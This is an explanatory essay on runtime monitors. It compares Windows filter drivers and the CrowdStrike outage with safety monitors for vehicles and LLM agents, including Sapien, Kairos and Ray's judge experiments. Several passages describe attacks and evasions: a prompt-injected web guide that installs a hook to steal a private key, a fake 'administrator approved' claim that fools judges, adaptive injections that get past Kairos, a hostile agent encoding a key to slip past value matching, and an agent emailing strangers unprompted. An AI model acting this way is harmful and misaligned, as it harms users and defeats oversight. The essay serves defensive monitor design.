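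Software agents have a similar problem when a tool doesn't work as described. In *Agenra*'s main example, an agent may email only the public part of a private report. A function called Sanitize selects the approved fields, and the monitor then labels the result Public. If a programming error leaves a confidential field in the result, the monitor still labels it Public and allows the email. The monitor's core has machine-checked proofs, but they assume that Sanitize works correctly.

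### Deciding with corrupted measurements

An engineer can allow for random sensor errors by adding a margin, because large errors are rare. But an attacker who controls a sensor can choose the error, so the engineer can't set the margin based on how often large errors normally occur.

*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, October 2026) works out when a Simplex-style monitor can still make the right decision. The example is a mobile phone network in which a learned controller spreads traffic among cells, and a fallback takes over if a cell is heading for overload. Some of the monitor's measurements come from customers' phones, which an attacker may own, and base stations calculate the rest.

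If the attacker can corrupt any *q* of the measurements, the monitor can recover the true state with certainty only if that state could still be determined after removing any 2*q* of them. The number doubles because the monitor can't identify which measurements are false.

For example, if one distance sensor on a car reads 20 metres and another reads 40, and either could be false, the monitor can't tell which to believe. A third sensor that reads 40 shows that the 20 is false, provided at most one reading is false. With *q* = 1, the car needs three sensors, so that one would remain after losing any two. In the phone network, each measurement reveals only part of the state, so an engineer can't just count measurements and has to calculate whether the condition holds.

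Al-Eryani proves that this condition is necessary and sufficient for a monitor that lets the learned controller run until the state crosses a trigger level. The proof assumes that the measurements have no noise, that the fallback takes over without delay, and that the attacker can steer the learned controller into the states the monitor can't distinguish.

One way an engineer can make the condition easier to meet is to have the monitor work out only the part of the state that the safety rule concerns. In a simulated ring of six cells with eight measurements, the monitor could tolerate one corrupted measurement when the rule covered every cell separately, two when it covered a single cell, and three when it covered only the total traffic.

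The other option is to add measurements that the attacker can't influence. With two trusted counters in the base stations, the monitor could tolerate one false measurement from the phones. Three counters determined the state by themselves, so the monitor could tolerate false measurements from all six phones. Authenticating the phones would not do the same, because it establishes which phone sent a number but not whether the number is correct.

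When the condition doesn't hold, the same measurements can fit both a safe state and an unsafe one. Al-Eryani simulated an attack of this kind against five monitors. A deviation above 1 meant overload:

| How the monitor decides | Largest deviation | When the fallback took over |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepts one possible state, which the attacker can choose | 52.9 | Never |
| Fits a single estimate to all the measurements | 0.77 | Step 14 |
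| Switches when it can't settle on one state | 0.23 | Step 5 |
| Switches when any possible state is past the trigger | 0.58 | Step 13 |
| The same, but with an estimate several steps old | 18.5 | Step 18 |

The fourth method is the best of these. It can't miss a dangerous state as long as the true state is among those it considers, and in the simulation it let the learned controller run for eight steps longer than the third method did. But it works out the state from a series of past measurements, so it has to project the result forward to the present. The last row shows what happens without that projection.

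Under this method, an attacker can still make the fallback take over at any time by pushing the network to the trigger level. Noise can have a similar effect even though the network stays safe. If there is too much noise, some possible state is always past the trigger, so the learned controller never runs.

Al-Eryani's argument also applies to a monitor that judges software agents only by the messages they send. If an attacker controls those messages, the monitor has no trusted measurement, so it can't tolerate even one corrupted source.

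### A wrong address and an uncertain email

In *Agenra*'s example, the agent has to send the report to Alice, whose address isn't known when the task starts. The policy names one trusted directory and allows the agent to send the report only to the address that directory returns.

This rule stops a malicious web page from supplying a different address. But if someone has broken into the directory and changed Alice's entry, the monitor stores the wrong address and allows the email to go there, as its rule requires. If a second lookup returns a different address, the monitor accepts neither address for the rest of the task. An attacker who returns the same wrong address every time gets past this check.

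The policy also allows only one attempt to send the report. Suppose the mail server accepts the email, but the connection breaks before the confirmation arrives. The tool returns an error, and neither the agent nor the monitor can determine whether Alice received the report. *Agenra*'s monitor deducts the attempt before the tool runs and never restores it, so it blocks a retry.

Suppose a monitor lets an agent email Alice a report once, and the attempt returns an error. If the email wasn't sent, Alice doesn't get the report. The monitor could allow a retry by not counting attempts that return errors, but if the email was sent despite the error, she would get it twice. Raising the limit to two would also allow a retry, but it would let the agent send a second copy even after a success. A payment should be limited to one attempt, but a harmless reminder could have a higher limit. The monitor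 can't tell by itself whether the email was sent, because that information is in the layer below. Retries would be safe if the mail server recognised repeated requests and ignored them.

### Should a broken monitor stop everything?

When a monitor crashes, is missing or can't reach a decision, the system can either let actions through (fail open) or stop them (fail closed). Windows does both, depending on the kind of filter.

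Device filters fail closed. Microsoft explains that an installer can register a filter for one device or a whole class of devices. If the registry lists a class filter but its driver file is missing, the device doesn't start and Windows shows error code 19, according to Yakub, a Microsoft employee. Some users had this problem after upgrading to Windows 8.1 because other companies had installed their filters in a non-standard way and the upgrade didn't carry them over properly.

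If a filter is on a device's list but its file is missing, Windows doesn't start the device, whether or not the filter has anything to do with security. A touchpad stops working even when the missing filter only added gestures.

The file-screening minifilter in Windows Server 2008 could fail open even when it had loaded and attached correctly. Microsoft describes a case where the minifilter receives no rules from the service that supplies them. It then blocks nothing and sends no warning when a user saves a forbidden file. Windows records the problem in its event log, but an administrator who checked only that the filter was attached would think it was working.

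For a software agent, failing closed is usually the better choice, since an email that doesn't go out today can go out tomorrow. But failing closed can still do harm partway through a job. Suppose an agent is moving customer records between databases. If the monitor breaks after the agent has deleted the old copies but before it has saved the new ones, stopping the agent loses the records.

In a moving vehicle, failing closed can't just mean blocking commands, because the car keeps rolling. Full braking is also dangerous if a truck is behind. Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 20 metres per second, with the truck 20 metres behind. If the truck's driver takes one second to react and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared, the truck needs 60 metres to stop.

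| The car's braking (m/s²) | The car stops after | Room for the truck | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 25 m | 45 m | The truck hits the car at about 12 m/s |
| 4 | 50 m | 70 m | The truck stops 10 m behind the car |

Braking at 4 m/s² causes a crash when an obstacle is 25 metres ahead, and braking at 8 m/s² causes one when the road is clear but a truck is close behind. The car therefore needs a fallback that takes its surroundings into account and still works when the monitor or its sensors have failed. If the car braked fully whenever its measurements were doubtful, an attacker could also cause a crash by interfering with one sensor.

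### Catching the mistake before it spreads

CrowdStrike's mistake was easy to detect by comparing the number of inputs the rule type defined with the number the driver supplied. An automatic check in its build tools, in production since 27 July 2024, now counts the inputs for each rule type, and it found no other mismatches. CrowdStrike also planned to have the validator reject rules that use more fields than the driver supplies, and it now tests every new rule before release instead of relying on one test of the rule type. Running a rule on the real interpreter is a better test than comparing it with a definition, because the definition may be wrong.

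The car could have a similar contract check. The limiter would declare its maximum of 4 when the car starts, and the filter would compare this with its assumption of 8. The filter could then block the learned controller from driving, or recalculate and start full braking at 50 metres. This works only for limits that somebody thought to declare, and it can't account for later changes, such as the road becoming wet an hour into the drive.

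Runtime checks can catch some of what the contract misses. On 25 July, CrowdStrike added a check that stops the interpreter from reading past the end of a list. This prevents the crash, but the software still has to handle a rule it can't evaluate. If it skips that one rule among many, it fails open for the attack the rule was meant to detect, which is much better than crashing the computer.

The safety filter could also compare the braking it commands with the braking it measures. After half a second of full braking, the car should have slowed from 20 to 16 metres per second, but with the limiter it has slowed only to 18. By then it is 15.5 metres from the obstacle. Even if the filter could switch the limiter off then, the car would need just over 20 metres to stop. The filter has to detect the limit earlier, for example through a brake test before the journey.

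Staged release limits the damage from mistakes that get past every check. A company sends an update to a small group of computers first, watches for problems, then moves on to larger groups. CrowdStrike adopted this for its rules after the crash and gave customers more control over when they receive updates to those rules. If the first group had contained 1% of the affected computers and CrowdStrike had stopped there, the faulty rule would have reached about 85,000 machines instead of 8.5 million.

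Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) announced that security companies in its partner programme must release updates gradually and monitor the results. Gradual release delays protection from new attacks for the computers that receive a rule last. It is also less effective when a failure is harder to notice than a crash, since a filter that has stopped blocking anything may appear to be working normally.

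### Moving security software out of the kernel

These checks make a failure less likely, and isolation limits the damage if one occurs. Microsoft says security companies still put drivers in the kernel because a driver there can monitor the whole system, start before most other software, resist attackers who have administrator rights and run faster. But a fault in the driver can crash Windows.

Microsoft's *What's next* describes another arrangement, in which a security product can run in user mode, like an ordinary program, and use the Windows endpoint security platform to observe and block activity. Microsoft gave security companies a private preview of the platform in 2025 and made it generally available on Windows 11 on 17 November 2026. The first release covers files, processes, the registry and the Object Manager, which handles programs' access to system resources. If a product or one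 of its rules causes trouble while Windows is starting, Windows has recovery mechanisms to restore the system.

The platform still needs a part in the kernel. DbgMan (2026), in *WESP*, reverse-engineered this part and found that it is itself a minifilter that Microsoft wrote in Rust. It has 45 event types and no built-in detections. Security products compile their rules in user mode and upload them, and the minifilter can then block a new process or make a file operation fail. It also checks which programs may control it, since malware that could upload rules could use the monitor against its owner.

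Like Falcon, this design has an interpreter in the kernel that runs rules delivered as data, but Microsoft now maintains the interpreter. If a security product reads invalid memory in its own user-mode code, the product crashes and Windows keeps running. A similar mistake in Microsoft's interpreter could still crash Windows and affect every product that relies on the platform. But engineers would have one interpreter to examine instead of one for each company, and Rust's safety checks prevent many errors of the kind that crashed csagent.sys.

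Adoption has only begun. Bitdefender and Sophos planned to release their first products on the platform by the end of 2026. CrowdStrike plans to follow with Falcon in the first quarter of 2027, when Microsoft also expects to offer a preview for Defender. Alex Ionescu, CrowdStrike's chief technology innovation officer, describes the platform as a way to "augment the kernel-level protection Falcon customers already count on". That suggests Falcon will use the platform alongside its kernel protection, so a fault in its kernel code could still crash Windows.

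## How does a learned model differ from a driver?

A driver runs code that its developer wrote for known kinds of request, whereas a language model chooses each action based on everything in its context, which can include text written by strangers. A monitor around an agent therefore has to account for things that most filter drivers can ignore, such as whether the user wanted an action and what the model will do if the monitor blocks it. A vehicle's neural controller is closer to a driver in this respect, since it can only output a steering angle and a throttle or brake setting.

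### Breaking the contract

Microsoft publishes rules for how a driver must handle each kind of request, and a driver that breaks them has a bug. A developer can write similar rules for a language model, but can't rely on the model to follow them. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, describe several ways an agent's actions can depart from what the user wanted. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads (prompt injection). An agent can also drift from its task or improvise without any attacker. In one case they cite, a web-browsing agent got a "not found" message, collected the site owner's contact details and sent unsolicited emails. A model may also have a goal that its operators never intended, and look for gaps in the monitor to pursue it.

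The Windows contract isn't complete either. OSR mentions "unwritten rules" about when a filter can look up a file's name without causing a deadlock, and says that Windows file systems behave differently from one another. Filter drivers also already deal with hostile software, which is why antivirus filters exist.

Malware and the user's own software are usually separate programs, so an antivirus filter can block one and leave the other alone. A single agent, however, may do useful work all morning and then follow an attacker's instructions after reading one email, with the same permissions throughout. Its monitor has to judge individual actions, because approving the agent as a whole says very little about whether its next action will be safe.

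### The same action in different tasks

An IRP has a type and parameters from a fixed list, and a request to delete a file means the same thing whichever program sends it. Tool calls also have names and parameters, but these may not be enough to tell whether a call is appropriate. Tiffany and colleagues give the example of a send_money tool. An agent should use it if the user asked for a refund to the person who sent money last week, but the same call would be theft if the user asked for a summary of the inbox.

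Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) similarly argue in *Contextual Agent Security* that deleting an email may be right or wrong depending on the email's content, the user's goal and whether the account is for work. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) therefore defines security as a relation between an action and its context rather than a property of the action.

Windows requests are complicated too, as the example of file deletion showed. OSR adds that one of the two codes for deletion comes with six flags, some of which exclude each other. Working through the codes is tedious, but a developer can do it once and write rules that hold for every program. The developer could not write one fixed rule for send_money that suits both the refund and the summary.

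Sapien, a monitor from Google, writes a new policy for each task. Before the agent starts, a language model reads the user's request and the tools' documentation and writes rules about which tool calls may follow which. For the refund, the agent must first list the transactions. It may then send money only to someone who sent money in the past week, and only in an amount that appears in that week's transactions. The model that writes the policy receives no emails or web pages at that stage, so an attacker can't use them to change the rules.

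Tiffany and colleagues test Sapien's policies against the worst case, in which an attacker controls every tool call the agent proposes. They check whether the policy would allow any sequence of calls that completes the attack. The policies ruled out 93–95% of attacks on AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for prompt injection, and 62–85% on Toolathlon, which has longer tasks. Agents completed nearly as many tasks with Sapien as without it.

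This handles changing tasks well, but the policy can only be as precise as the request. If a user says "complete the items on my to-do list", for example, Sapien leaves a gap in the policy and fills it after the agent fetches the list, so anyone who can edit the list may influence what the agent is allowed to do.

### What happens after a refusal

When Windows refuses a request, the program gets an error code and runs whatever its developer wrote to handle it. A language model reads the refusal and may try something else. This helps if the model finds a permitted way to finish the task, but as Chinaei points out, a denial is also information that can shape the model's later actions.

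*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) shows that monitors are hard to evaluate because agents can respond differently to a refusal. Suppose two agents behave identically when unmonitored, and a monitor makes the same errors on both. After a refusal, one agent stops and the other proposes a new harmful action. The monitor is much less useful for the second agent, but nobody could tell this from recordings of unmonitored runs.

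Ray also ran an agent on the same tasks with and without a monitor, a small language model that judged each call. In 389 paired runs, 34 attacks succeeded only without the monitor and 5 succeeded only with it. With a second monitor, which blocked far fewer calls, 29 attacks succeeded only without it and 22 succeeded only with it. That difference is small enough to be chance, so the test doesn't show that the second monitor helped. Ray concludes that blocking a call changes what the agent does next, sometimes for the worse.

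In a larger test of 949 runs, the stricter monitor cut successful attacks from 45 to 4. It also blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25% to 18%.

### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a program

Some rules are impossible to enforce from outside a program, however well written. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) considers monitors that observe a program's steps and stop it before a step that would break a rule. Such a monitor can observe what the program has done so far, but not what it will do later or would have done in other circumstances.

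Schneider proves that these monitors can enforce only safety properties, which say that some bad thing never happens. More exactly, let *P* be the set of permitted executions, where an execution is a sequence of steps. *P* is a safety property if every execution *σ* outside *P* goes wrong at some definite point *i*, after which nothing can repair it:

if *σ* ∉ *P*, there is an *i* such that *σ*[..*i*]*τ* ∉ *P* for every continuation *τ*,

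where *σ*[..*i*] is the execution up to step *i*. The monitor has to stop the program just before that point.

Schneider's example is a rule that a program may not send messages after reading a file. The monitor needs two states, "no file read" and "file read". Once the program reads a file, the monitor moves to the second state and stops the program if it tries to send a message. Dongol's monitor, which withdrew an agent's access to web pages after an untrusted email, enforces the same kind of rule. Schneider warns that the rule works only if the engineer has identified every way of sending a message, and some may be deep inside the system. An agent might send data by email, in a web address or by publishing code.

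Other rules are not safety properties, or are safety properties that a monitor still can't enforce by stopping the program:

| Rule | Why stopping the program can't enforce it |
| --- | --- |
| A customer who pays eventually gets the service | The service may always come later, so there is no definite point of failure |
| A program's messages reveal nothing about a secret | The answer depends on what the program would have sent if the secret had been different |
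| Nobody waits more than ten seconds for a resource | Stopping the program doesn't stop the clock |

An agent that abandons its task violates no safety property. Tiffany and colleagues accept this limit for Sapien, which has no forbidden call to block if injected text causes the agent to stop working.

To protect secrets, a monitor can enforce a stricter rule that is a safety property. Tether's labels work this way, but they cause some false alarms. Schneider's result explains why better engineering can reduce those false alarms but not eliminate them.

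Timing matters most for vehicles. A monitor can enforce a rule such as "start braking within half a second" only by sending a braking command itself, as a Simplex monitor does through its fallback controller.

### What a monitor gains by holding actions back

A monitor can enforce more rules if it can suppress a program's actions and insert others, as well as stop the program. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) studies such monitors and sets two requirements for them. Soundness means that the actions the monitor outputs always obey the rule. Transparency means that if the program was already obeying the rule, the monitor doesn't change the effect of the program's actions.

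In one of their examples, a program at a market can take apples and pay for them in either order, but it must pay for whatever it takes. When the program takes three apples, a monitor that can only stop it must either allow the action, after which the program may never pay, or stop the program and possibly interrupt an honest purchase. An edit automaton can suppress the action and wait. If the program then pays for three apples, the automaton releases both actions together. If the program does anything else, the automaton issues a warning and cancels the purchase.

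Ligatti and colleagues prove that an edit automaton can enforce any property of finite executions by suppressing every action until the sequence so far is legal, then inserting the suppressed actions.

The proof requires that the program can continue while its actions wait, but a program that reads a file usually needs the contents before its next step. Ligatti and colleagues show that even an edit automaton enforces only safety properties if it must deal with each action before the next one arrives and the program can attempt any sequence of actions. Reddy (2009), in *Program Monitoring in a Mandatory-results Model*, analyses monitors that must return a result for every action and finds that they can enforce all safety policies and some others.

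Ray applies this theory to agents. A monitor that decides on each action just before it becomes irreversible, and never interferes with an agent that obeys the rule, can enforce only safety properties. It can't enforce the rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". An edit automaton can enforce that rule by holding the payment until the confirmation arrives.

The theory also assumes that the monitor can tell whether an action breaks the rule. Ray compares three rules for an assistant:

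- It may not send any one person more than a fixed amount of money per day.
- It may not send anything after the user withdraws access.
- It may not email personal information to anyone outside an approved list.

Ordinary code can exactly enforce the payment limit and the withdrawal of access. The rule about personal information is harder to enforce, because someone or something has to decide whether a text contains any. Sapien has the same difficulty with a rule that an email must faithfully summarise a document, and uses a language model to judge whether it does.

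### How Kairos holds an agent's actions

Kairos (Hempel et al., October 2026) combines fixed rules, a way to hold actions back, and a judge for cases the rules don't settle. The agent runs in a virtual machine, and Kairos runs outside that machine and receives every file operation on the user's working folder and every network request.

In the paper's main example, an agent is setting up a code project for a user, Alice. It reads a web guide with instructions to install a hook, a script that runs whenever someone saves a new version of the code. Many projects use hooks, so refusing them all would break legitimate work. But this guide comes from an attacker, and the hook will steal Alice's private key. When the agent writes the hook file, Kairos has not yet received any information that distinguishes it from a harmless one.

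For each effect, meaning an operation that would change something outside the virtual machine, Kairos asks three questions in order:

1. Does one of the operator's rules forbid it? If so, Kairos refuses it.
2. Do the values that steer it, such as the recipient or the web address, come from a trusted source? The rest of the content need not, since a summary of an email naturally contains text from the email.
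3. May the data it carries go to that destination?

If the answers to the second and third questions are both yes, Kairos releases the effect. Otherwise it defers the decision. For example, Kairos releases a request that carries public data to an address mentioned in the user's task, but defers the decision if the address appeared only in an email.

What happens next depends on whether the agent needs an answer:

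| Deferred effect | What Kairos does | What the agent gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A change to a file | Applies it to a temporary copy | The changed copy |
| A request whose answer the agent can do without | Holds the request | A stand-in result |
| A request whose answer the agent needs, such as fetching a page | Asks the judge before sending it | The real answer or a refusal |

Kairos puts the new hook file in the temporary copy and lets the agent continue. When the agent saves a version of the code, the hook runs and tries to send Alice's key to the attacker. The policy blocks that request. The judge now has good evidence about the hook and tells Kairos to discard it, so the file never reaches Alice's real folder.

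Everything the agent does after a deferral may depend on the deferred effect, so Kairos holds the later effects too and must settle them as a group before anything built on a stand-in result leaves the virtual machine. The judge can be a person, another set of rules or, as in the tests, a separate language model without tools. It receives the user's task, the policy, the held effects and a record of what led to them. It can decide only the effects that the policy deferred, and can't overturn a refusal by a fixed rule. If its answer is unreadable, Kairos refuses.

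Kairos can discard the agent's changes but can't erase them from the model's context. After a refusal, the context may still contain text indicating that an email was sent. Kairos therefore notifies the agent of the effects it withheld and instructs it to continue with the rest of the task. This reduces the confusion a refusal can cause, although the model may still react badly.

### Staged state and a pending IRP

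A filter driver can also postpone a decision by keeping an IRP pending, as an antivirus filter does while it scans a file. The program that requested the operation may wait, or do other work if its developer allowed for that, but nothing that depends on the operation can happen until the operation does.

If Kairos had only kept the write pending, the hook would not have existed when the agent saved its code, so it would not have run and the judge would have had no new evidence. A pending IRP gives a monitor time to examine a request. Staged state, the temporary copy with the agent's changes in it, also lets the monitor examine the consequences of the request while Kairos can still discard them.

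Windows has a filter that works more like this. According to Microsoft's *Unified Write Filter (UWF) overlay location and size*, it intercepts writes to a protected volume and redirects them to an overlay in memory or on disk. An overlay in memory disappears when the computer restarts. Microsoft's *uwfmgr.exe* describes how an administrator can make a particular file or deletion permanent by committing it. Microsoft supports the filter only in the Enterprise, Education and IoT Enterprise editions of Windows. The filter stages file changes as Kairos does, but unlike Kairos it doesn't hold network requests, and the administrator has to work out which changes to keep.

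In Ligatti and colleagues' terms, Kairos suppresses an effect and may insert it later, so it can enforce some rules that a monitor limited to allowing and refusing can't. It loses that advantage when the agent needs a real response, such as the contents of a web page. The request for the page could carry a secret in its address, so Kairos has to decide whether to allow it before sending it.

### What the judge contributed

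Hempel and colleagues tested Kairos on AgentDojo, which has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 cases with an injected instruction. GPT-4.1 served as both the agent and the judge. They compared Kairos with several other defences, including Progent, where a language model writes rules for tool calls, and CaMeL, which turns the user's request into a program and runs that:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
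| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% |
| Kairos without a judge | About the same as with one | 42.7% |
| Kairos | 2.7% | 85.1% |

The version without a judge refused everything the policy would have deferred. It stopped about as many attacks as the full version but completed half as many tasks. So in this test, the fixed policy provided the security, and holding effects for a judge let the agent complete more tasks. The gain over the undefended agent, from 82.7% to 85.1%, is too small to mean much because the team ran each configuration only once.

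The policy alone released 83% of effects in ordinary runs. A person in the judge's place would have had to review the remaining 17%, which may be practical for a short task but not for an agent that works through the night. The language model used as the judge wrongly refused only one effect in those runs.

Holding effects worked less well on open-ended tasks. On a second benchmark, AgentDyn, Kairos reduced the attack success rate from 37.8% to 1.7%, but the agent completed only 37.1% of tasks while under attack, compared with 55.5% for an undefended agent. Tasks that continued past one held effect kept 90% of their usual success rate, and those that continued past two or more kept 62%. Later steps often needed the real result of an earlier step rather than a stand-in.

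### Confinement and authorisation

Hempel and colleagues separate two claims about Kairos. Confinement means that every effect leaving the virtual machine passes through Kairos, no effect becomes irreversible before Kairos releases it, and nobody outside observes an effect that Kairos refuses. Authorisation means that Kairos releases the right effects.

Confinement holds even if the agent is hostile, whether because of injected text, a flaw in its training or a hidden goal. It rests on three assumptions:

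- The virtual machine has no other channels to the outside.
- The company that hosts the language model doesn't work with the attacker. The agent has to communicate with that company to function, and Kairos logs this traffic but lets it through.
- The host computer and Kairos itself work correctly.

These assumptions are substantial, but engineers can examine each one without knowing anything about the model's goals. This is the best available reply to the worry that a model, unlike a driver, may not follow any contract.

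Nobody can guarantee authorisation in the same way. Kairos can't track data through a language model, so it compares output values with input values, ignoring differences in capitalisation and spacing. This assumes that an agent may follow an attacker's instructions but won't disguise values to hide their origin. A hostile agent could encode Alice's key and send it to an address trusted under the policy. Kairos wouldn't match the encoded key to the original and could release the request without sending it to the judge. The request would still pass through the monitor, so confinement would hold, but the key would leak.

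The AgentDojo results are evidence about authorisation only. The benchmark simulates its tools inside one program, so it could not test a virtual machine boundary. Kairos received each simulated tool call as an event, and its policy specified which tools were reversible and which argument gave the destination. At a real boundary, Kairos would receive file operations and web requests without that information, and would probably have to defer more of them.

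### Judges make mistakes too

A learned judge can handle questions that fixed rules can't, such as whether an edit contains malicious code, a question outside the scope of Tether's trials. But an attacker can try to manipulate its verdict through the text it reads, as with AgentBouncer's language model.

In Ray's tests, adding a short claim that an administrator had already approved the action raised the share of harmful items that a judge missed by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 language models. Ray also tried to adjust 23 judges so that each would miss at most 5% of harmful items, but every judge ended up blocking everything. The items were short instructions without surrounding context, which makes the task harder than a real monitor's. Kairos's judge did far better with a full record to read.

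An attacker who adapts can still get past Kairos. On AutoDojo, a benchmark where a language model rewrites each injection over six rounds, 8.8% of attacks on Kairos succeeded, compared with 52.4% without a defence. The successful attacks exploited tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, so the judge treated the document's instructions as the user's own. The attacker in this benchmark learned only whether each attempt worked, and one who knew exactly what input the judge receives could probably do better.

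Kairos limits the harm by giving the judge authority over deferred effects only. An operator can write a fixed rule that forbids an agent from deleting a project's history, and the judge can't override that rule even if it is persuaded to. The AgentDojo tests used no such rules, because the team didn't want its knowledge of the attacks to improve the score.

### Retraining behind the same interface

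A company can retrain a language model and offer it under the same name, with the same tools and tool-call format. A monitor that checks only the interface would detect no change, although the agent might now react differently to refusals or follow injected text more often.

Drivers change too, and a new version of a disk driver still accepts the same requests. But its developer can list what changed and test those parts, while nobody can make such a list for a retrained model.

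Some guarantees still hold after retraining because they never depended on the model. The argument for Simplex covers any commands a neural controller might send, and confinement in Kairos covers any agent inside the virtual machine. According to Hempel and colleagues, defences built into the agent's own software are in a weaker position because their guarantees must be established again whenever the agent is updated.

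Measured results are less durable. Hempel and colleagues ran the same monitor and judge with three different agents on AgentDojo:

| Agent | Attacks that succeeded without Kairos | With Kairos | Ordinary tasks completed with Kairos |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 47.0% | 2.7% | 85.1% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 28.3% | 1.3% | 84.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32.3% | 2.4% | 32.3% |

Attack success stayed below 3% for all three, which is encouraging. The score in the last column is low mostly because Llama completed only 29.8% of the tasks without Kairos.

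Changing the judge can also matter. In a smaller test on banking tasks, replacing a larger judge with a small one lowered a combined score for security and usefulness by 10.7 to 12.5 points with two of the three agents. If a company uses a hosted model as its judge, its monitor could therefore make different mistakes after the provider updates the model, even if nobody has changed the policy, the virtual machine or the agent.
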